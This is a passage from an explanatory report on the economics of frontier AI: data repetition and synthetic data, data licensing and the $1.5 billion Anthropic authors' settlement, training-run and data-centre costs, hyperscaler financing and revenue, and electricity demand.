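If η is 1, repeated text is as useful as new text, and if it is 0, the extra epochs add nothing. The second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. The value of later epochs depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter. With eight epochs and 5 tokens per parameter, η was zero or lower. With 300 tokens per parameter it was about 0.65, so one billion unique tokens read eight times were worth about 1 + 7 × 0.65, or 5.6 billion, new ones.

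Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

where D includes the repeats. This gives 5.5 epochs at the Chinchilla ratio and about 10 at 300 tokens per parameter. The models that need the most text for their size are therefore also the ones that tolerate the most repetition, which softens the extreme case in the table above. In practice, four epochs is common enough that *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained four times on a collection of about 570 billion high-quality tokens, for a total of 2.28 trillion.

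Repeating data can only extend brute-force scaling so far, though the limit depends partly on the training method. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the lowest loss achievable with 500 million unique tokens comes from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes through the data. Making the model larger or adding more passes then increases the loss, so more compute doesn't help. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with the usual training settings, but when they penalised large parameter values about 30 times as strongly, they could keep improving the model by making it larger.

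The order of the repeats also matters. Finishing all passes over one portion of the text before starting the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase, even though the model saw the same tokens.

These experiments used models of up to 2 billion parameters, and most were far smaller, so the exact numbers are not a reliable guide to frontier models. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection of text stayed ahead of models that kept receiving new but randomly chosen text. Mohri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but only for models with enough capacity and training to learn from poor text.

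Training on the same text more than once does not delay the forecast date, because Villalobos and colleagues had already accounted for it. They estimated that repetition multiplies the effective supply of data by three to five, which covers between one and two years of growth if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training text that a model produces. The simplest approach is to have a model rewrite web pages in clearer prose or as questions and answers, keeping the facts from the page. A more ambitious approach is to have the model write whole textbooks from a list of topics.

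Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these approaches by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training only on web text, and training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to generate the synthetic text brought no reliable benefit. This suggests that rewriting helps by presenting the content better rather than by adding knowledge, since a stronger model would have had more knowledge to add.

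The speed-up is large partly because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so a developer who already filters strictly would probably gain less. Larger models also did slightly worse with a high share of synthetic text, so the benefit may shrink for frontier models.

A later study, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), found that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best. Benchmark scores peaked at 16.8 when 60 to 80% of the text was synthetic, compared with 13.8 when none was. The two studies used different prompts and measures of success, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that a model still needs original web text, which according to the later study preserves common sense and variety in language.

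*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that its developers keep updating so that its rewrites stay useful to the model being trained. The generator got 5.2 times as much out of a limited amount of text as repeating it did. At the old growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a gain of that size would extend the supply by almost two years. But the test used models of at most 2 billion parameters, with a tenth of the text they would normally need.

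Generating synthetic text takes little compute. An 8-billion-parameter generator needs 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes, at 2 operations per parameter. Ten trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.2% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and reading the source pages would add a similar amount.

A common worry is model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasings gradually disappear as researchers train each new model on the previous one's output. Kang and colleagues saw no such damage from rewritten pages but did see signs of it with textbooks. They tested only one generation, though, and the web now contains the output of many generations of models. Developers who keep human text in the mixture avoid the worst of the problem.

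Synthetic data is easier to vet in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a generated proof or program before it enters the training data. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a data shortage, mainly because of successes in fields like these. They were less sure about ordinary prose, which has no comparable check.

### What developers pay for

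Collecting web text costs very little, and the filters are small programs that run quickly. Testing a filter is more expensive, because a developer has to train models on its output and compare them, as Mohri and colleagues did. This testing is part of the cost of data, but it appears in the accounts as compute.

Books cost more than web text. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Publishers such as Wiley and Vox Media, and platforms such as Reddit, have also sold licences to AI companies. Most individual writers on the web have no one to negotiate such deals for them.

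Paying people to write and grade examples is a much larger expense. Surge AI, which supplies this work, has had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. Another supplier, Snorkel AI, reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion in 2026, triple the figure a year earlier, 姚 reports. Experts are worth paying under Snorkel's method because a few of their rules can label many records. For a cancer hospital in New York, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, and a program applied them to the whole collection. The specialists also labeled 3,200 records themselves to check the results. The resulting model identified a type of breast cancer with 93% accuracy, and the experts had to read only a small fraction of the records.

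Reinforcement learning needs practice environments. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a software project, a bug to fix and a set of hidden tests that grade the result. Someone has to build each one and make sure a model can't pass by cheating. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data spending, including these environments, in the billions of dollars, but doesn't break this down by company or type of data.

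In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, which is about $40 billion a year at that pace. If it spent $2 billion to $4 billion a year on data, that would be 5% to 10% as much. Those data figures are guesses within Epoch AI's "billions". Anthropic's compute spending also covers serving customers, so data spending would be a higher percentage of research compute alone.

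### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment to writers for training data came from a lawsuit. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had used to train Claude. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully obtained millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the news agency AP (2026). Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

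Authors and publishers filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 works in the settlement, and only about 350 class members opted out, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the lawyers originally asked for $300 million, but the court set aside roughly $101.5 million.

No class member filed an appeal in time, although some lawyers filed notices of their own, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). The report put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per work after fees and expenses. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the payment as expected in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest depends on a final $450 million plus interest from Anthropic, whose instalments run until September 2027. Dividing that sum by the number of works gives about $930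 more for each, which matches the estimate in the ChatGPT Is Eating the World blog post *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). That would bring the total to a little over $3,100 per work.

Authors often have to share payments from the Anthropic settlement with their publishers. Strauss (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the settlement list, can expect about $21 million if it receives half of $3,000 for each.

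At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in two weeks as it will pay for the whole settlement. Alsup had found the training itself lawful, so the authors' strongest claim concerned the piracy. A company that buys its books avoids that claim, so the payment is not a market price for training on a book. The settlement also left the wider copyright dispute unresolved. The New York Times, the Authors Guild and the music publisher Concord had all brought their own cases against AI companies by 2024.

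### What the writers would be owed

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch. They assumed a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, 1,000 words would cost $2.14 and a 70,000-word novel would cost $150.

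A token is about 0.8 of a word, so a trillion tokens would cost about $1.7 billion, and DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion would have cost about $25 billion. Kandpal and Raffel made this estimate for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training in every case. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek V3. For eight of the ten companies they examined, the cost of the text exceeded a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it exceeded the entire year's revenue.

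Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose a wage and a writing speed that keep the estimate low. Thirty words a minute leaves no time for thought or research, and at these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write. Its fifteenth edition cost $32 million, nearly 400 times as much. The Anthropic settlement paid about 20 times the $150 they allow for a novel.

Other assumptions raise the estimate. It counts every word, including advertisements and spam, as if someone had written it to order. It also charges the full cost to each model, although the same text can train any number of models. Many of the 64 models were trained on the same web pages. If ten developers had split the cost of a common collection equally, each would have paid a tenth.

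A text's value to a developer also differs from the cost of writing it. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that halving Chinchilla's training text would have raised its loss by only about 0.02 nats, or 1%. A developer would pay a great deal to have some text rather than none, but very little for any one page, because a model can learn nearly the same things from billions of other pages. This weakens individual writers' bargaining position, although it doesn't settle what is fair.

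The comparison with training costs is also out of date. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the cost of training a model, including hardware, energy and in some cases staff. A company's total spending on compute is now much larger than that training cost. At their rates, the 18 trillion tokens for a 10^26 run at the Chinchilla ratio would cost about $31 billion. That is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a year at its recent pace, and Anthropic could reuse the text for its next model. Data would still be one of the largest costs of building a model, but not hundreds of times larger than everything else a frontier company buys.

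Kandpal and Raffel consider the objection that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that an engineer who earns a promotion after reading a blog post about a programming language owes the blogger nothing. But the engineer is one reader, while a company can sell a model's output to millions of people, including the blogger's own customers. They also acknowledge that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models. One answer they propose is a royalty on a model's revenue, so that a small developer would owe little until its model succeeded. Paying it would require knowing who wrote each page, and most web pages don't reliably record their author.

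## What does it cost to train a frontier model and build its data centres?

The cost of a frontier model can mean the cost of its final training run, all the research behind it, the data centres, or serving its users. A final run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip rental, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and one large data centre costs about $35 billion. Much of the confusion about whether AI is cheap or very expensive comes from people quoting one of these figures in place of another.

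### The final training run

A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, is a useful example. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, and a well-run job gets about 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips it lasts 29 days. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour it costs about $140 million, which includes electricity and the owner's profit.

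Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same method for Chinese developers but assume that chips run at only 15 to 35% of peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3. They assume much lower speeds for reinforcement learning, because most of that stage consists of generating the model's attempts, and chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in training.

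| Assumptions for 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, $2 an hour | 69 million | $140 million |
| 35% of peak, $1.50 an hour | 80 million | $120 million |
| 15% of peak, $3 an hour | 187 million | $560 million |
| First row, but with a fifth of the FLOP spent on RL at 10% of peak | 112 million | $220 million |

In the last row, RL accounts for a fifth of the arithmetic but half of the chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would raise the cost in the first row to $180 million.

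None of these figures includes experiments, failed runs, salaries or data. They also apply only if someone else has already bought the chips. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100, so building the capacity used in the example would cost about $5 billion, 36 times the rent for the run.

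### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is probably DeepSeek's low figure for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

This price is believable for a final run. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Dividing the model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, close to the rate in the example. The run was cheap mainly because it used only about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP.

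DeepSeek stated that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into V3. Post-training, which follows pretraining and the extension to longer texts, accounts for only 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000.

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 tried four learning rates for a single stage of fine-tuning, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting took about 37,000 GPU-hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long training took, because the developers consider a single dollar figure unrepresentative.

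### Research compute and the cost of serving users

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the charge. The reported figures are approximate because they came from documents for investors and included projections for the last months of the year.

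Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of spending on research and training compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

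If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a company that copies the results can save most of it. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The MIT study's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly several times too high. At the rates in the example, such a run would cost $5.5 billion, more than OpenAI's entire budget for research and training compute for the year. Epoch AI instead assumes that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The top of both ranges gives only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that if OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

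Serving users cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion in 2024, excluding what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that ten times as much use costs an AI company roughly ten times as much. Ordinary software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run for one more customer. AI companies also have to reserve capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Unused chips reduce margins, while a shortage drives customers to competitors, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

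### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run, including electricity and hardware depreciation during the run, for 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute at release. This cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4's run cost an estimated $40 million, although its hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. If the trend continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

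Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from this method, so the forecast is equivalent to about $2 billion in rent, enough for 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the rates in the example. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Renting that much computing power would have cost about $700 million, while the method of Cottier and colleagues puts the cost at $350 million. Their trend gives $310 million for that date, so costs in mid-2025 were in line with the forecast.

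Since then there has been no public sign of a larger run. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about 100-fold with each generation, although Epoch expected growth to resume. The limit Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models works out at about $70 million by Cottier and colleagues' method, and many of the models used considerably less, according to a line backslashN quotes. Companies disclose so little that a billion-dollar run may exist, but Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs that cost less than a tenth of that.

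The forecast may have been more accurate about total spending than about single runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's 2024 figures imply a ratio of about ten, which includes compute for research on later models. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely, pay and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49% of the development cost, and energy made up only 2 to 6%.

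### What a gigawatt costs

Companies describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, the building, construction work, and electrical and cooling equipment.

Cooling also uses power, so a site that draws 1 GW in total has room for fewer servers and costs closer to $30 billion. Two estimates of the "cost per gigawatt" can therefore differ by $14 billion and both be right. New Carlisle, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW of total power, is close to the lower figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt costs up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

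A newer model from Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly cost, for a large American cloud company with 1 GW of Nvidia's GB200 servers. The company has to recover enough each year to replace its equipment and pay its investors. If it pays a price P for equipment that lasts n years, and its investors require a return r, the yearly charge is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

For example, with a five-year life and a 7% return, the annual charge is 24% of the price. Epoch AI uses 24% for servers and networking and 13% for buildings, which last longer. At the 2025 prices, these rates give $7.2 billion a year for the hardware and $1.8 billion for everything else. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion a year, using Epoch AI's figures of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's own total, based on updated prices, is $8.5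 billion a year.

That total depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. A gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

### Spending has outgrown cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft build much of this capacity and rent a large part of it to AI developers. The table shows their combined capital spending. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Quartz, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the companies' October 2026 forecasts.

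| Year | Capital spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $224 billion | |
| 2025 | $413 billion | 84% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | about 77% |

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion that year.

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), about 75% of spending by these four companies and the software company Oracle goes on AI. At that share, the four would spend roughly $550 billion on AI in 2026. Higher prices also explain some of the growth. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of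 its budget to more expensive memory chips. Even so, investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The companies used to pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

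Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow. Over the preceding twelve months the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expects spending on servers and processors to reach $380 billion in 2026. That would lower profits by about $63 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years, or $127 billion if it lasts three. The investor Michael Burry has argued that the companies assume lifetimes that are too long. Rents and second-hand prices for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago have held up well so far, which suggests otherwise. FactSet adds that this partly reflects the shortage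 of chips, so it may not last.

### Who supplies the rest

Borrowing has filled much of the gap. New debt covered 9% of the five companies' capital spending in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, although about $40 billion of that is mainly for taxes on employees' shares. The five have promised about another $820 billion in rent on buildings they do not yet occupy, which does not count as debt on their balance sheets.

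Most of them can afford this, since their total debt is no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The exception is Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above speculative grade.

AI developers have much less cash than the cloud companies, so they rely on their suppliers' credit to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits from sales of these systems, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of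 that protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of debt, raised with support from Google, funds buildings with 1.43 GW of server power.

The deals work out at about $34 billion per gigawatt for hardware and $11 billion for buildings, which roughly confirms Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop growth soon, because investors lent much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But those investors took only 13% of the hardware debt without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in this way by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require about $690 billion of debt, and either the guarantees would have to grow in proportion or lenders would have to accept far more of the risk.

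### Can revenue catch up?

Demand for computing is strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue grew by 63% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when customers had signed contracts for another $462 billion. By the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, and the company said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

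However, cloud contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers. Their payments count as revenue for the cloud companies even when the money comes from investors. The spending pays off in the end only if people and businesses outside the industry buy enough AI.

*AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post from early 2026, cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending. The industry was then earning $50 billion to $100 billion. The post also finds that a year's revenue from AI covers about 15% of a year's capital spending. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data centre earns money for several years.

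Epoch AI's figures imply that owning and running a data centre costs about a fifth of its purchase price each year ($8.5 billion on $44 billion). If 75% of the four companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 went on AI, they invested about $860 billion, which adds roughly $170 billion a year in such costs. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year by late 2026, assuming Anthropic's stayed at its May level, but that also has to cover researchers and other staff. The gap could still close, because other AI products bring in money and AI improves the advertising business at Google and Meta. But a trillion dollars of spending in 2027, with the same share for AI, would add about $150 billion to the yearly cost, so revenue has to keep growing very fast.

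OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion that quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and spent $1.8 billion on inference, a margin of roughly 50% before other costs. Its research spending turned this into a loss, so OpenAI's losses don't show that it loses money on each answer. It could spend less on research, but customers might then leave for better models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, three times its 2025 budget. If revenue stops growing while such commitments continue, the companies that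 built data centres for OpenAI will share the loss.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, its worst day ever, and Amazon's fell by about 7% that evening. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*, notes that both companies had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after good results despite its own huge spending. Slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors, so spending on data centres does not fully explain these falls. It had more to do with the wider sell-off on 5 November, when the Nasdaq index lost 5.5% and Reuters cited worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make selling shares a more expensive way to raise money, but none of the four cloud companies has announced a large cut in spending.

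The present rate of growth can't continue for long, even if the investments pay off. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of those chips, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off instead, companies would still add chips every year, and each new generation would do more computation per dollar.

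## How much power does it take, and what could stop the growth?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, as much as 9,000 American homes use in a year. That is a tiny part of what the world's data centres consume, and it adds little to the cost of the run. Getting enough power to one place quickly is harder. The largest sites can now draw about a gigawatt (GW), and in some regions developers wait years for a grid connection. But they have kept building larger sites, and a shortage of memory chips now looks at least as likely to slow them as a shortage of electricity.

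### From chip-hours to gigawatt-hours

The example run in the previous section took 69 million chip-hours on H100s. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW). The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the average to about 1.4 kW per chip, so the run uses

69 million hours × 1.4 kW = 97 GWh.

On 100,000 chips, the training run draws 140 megawatts (MW) for 29 days. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for about $8 million of the $140 million in chip rent.

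A real run gives a similar figure. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates the cluster's peak demand at 27 MW, or 1.7 kW per chip. At constant peak demand, the run would have used 47 GWh. At the same energy per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 117 GWh.

Newer chips use less energy for the same computation. Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the whole site worked on the example run at 40% of peak speed, it would finish the run in under two days and use roughly 61 GWh.

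### Power use grows despite better chips

The ranking below uses the power available to each site's computers, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates the figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Date | Largest AI data centre | Power for computers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
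| June 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The planned sites would raise it more slowly, from 1,037 to 2,263 MW in 19 months, or a doubling about every 17 months. Someone could still announce a larger site, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could hold the record in mid-2028 are probably already under construction.

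The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year compared with 2.3-fold for power. The ratio of these rates is 1.4, consistent with the roughly 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

A 40% gain is large by the standards of most technologies, but the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year, which spreads their energy use over more time. The power that a frontier run draws therefore grows by a factor of

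5 / (1.4 × 1.4) ≈ 2.6 a year.

If chips had not improved, the factor would be 3.6. A developer who keeps training compute constant, as Anthropic may roughly have done with many of its 2026 models, needs about 29% less energy for its training run each year. Total demand can still rise, because running experiments and serving users also take chips.

### Total demand, and how much of it is training

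AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. Capacity is the most they can draw, and actual use is lower.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 GW, of which the example run would account for one five-thousandth. Data centres use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused sites grew by 50%. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

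Forecasts differ mainly in how much slowdown they assume. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of global demand, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple in five years. That is growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA says shortages of equipment and chips make faster growth less likely before 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) shows that the IEA kept to a similar outlook in November.

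Epoch AI instead bases its forecasts on past trends. In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. Anthropic expects the country's AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) includes a much higher claim, that data centres could take 20% of the world's electricity by 2035. That would require growth far beyond the IEA's projection. Koomey and Masanet warn in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour.

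Companies publish too little to show how much of this electricity goes to training. If OpenAI's power use in 2024 was split the same way as its spending on compute, about a quarter went to serving users, about 7% to final training runs and the rest to other research.

The energy needed to serve a model depends on what people ask it to do. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave oven uses more than that in ten seconds. If a billion people each sent five such messages a day, answering them would take about a month to use as much energy as the example run. The IEA reports that the energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips account for only a factor of about 1.4, so most of the saving must come from better software and smaller models.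 But video generation, long reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer, and people are using them more.

### Bills, pollution, water and local opposition

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. If the local grid has spare capacity, the utility sells more power from the same plants and lines, so each customer can pay a smaller share of the cost of running them. If the utility has to build more, all its customers may pay for the construction unless regulators charge the data centre for it.

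Up to 2025, the measured effect on household electricity prices was small or favourable. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found lower average retail prices tended to occur in states where demand grew. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. These are only correlations, and developers may have chosen those states because they had cheap power to spare.

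More recent evidence is less favourable. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some analysts blame the grid operator's demand forecasts more than the demand itself. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Wholesale power is only part of a household bill, which also pays for the local network.

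The clearest harm is local air pollution. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its first Colossus site. University of Tennessee researchers, in an analysis for *TIME*, found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards. Many other data centres are far from homes or draw their power from the grid.

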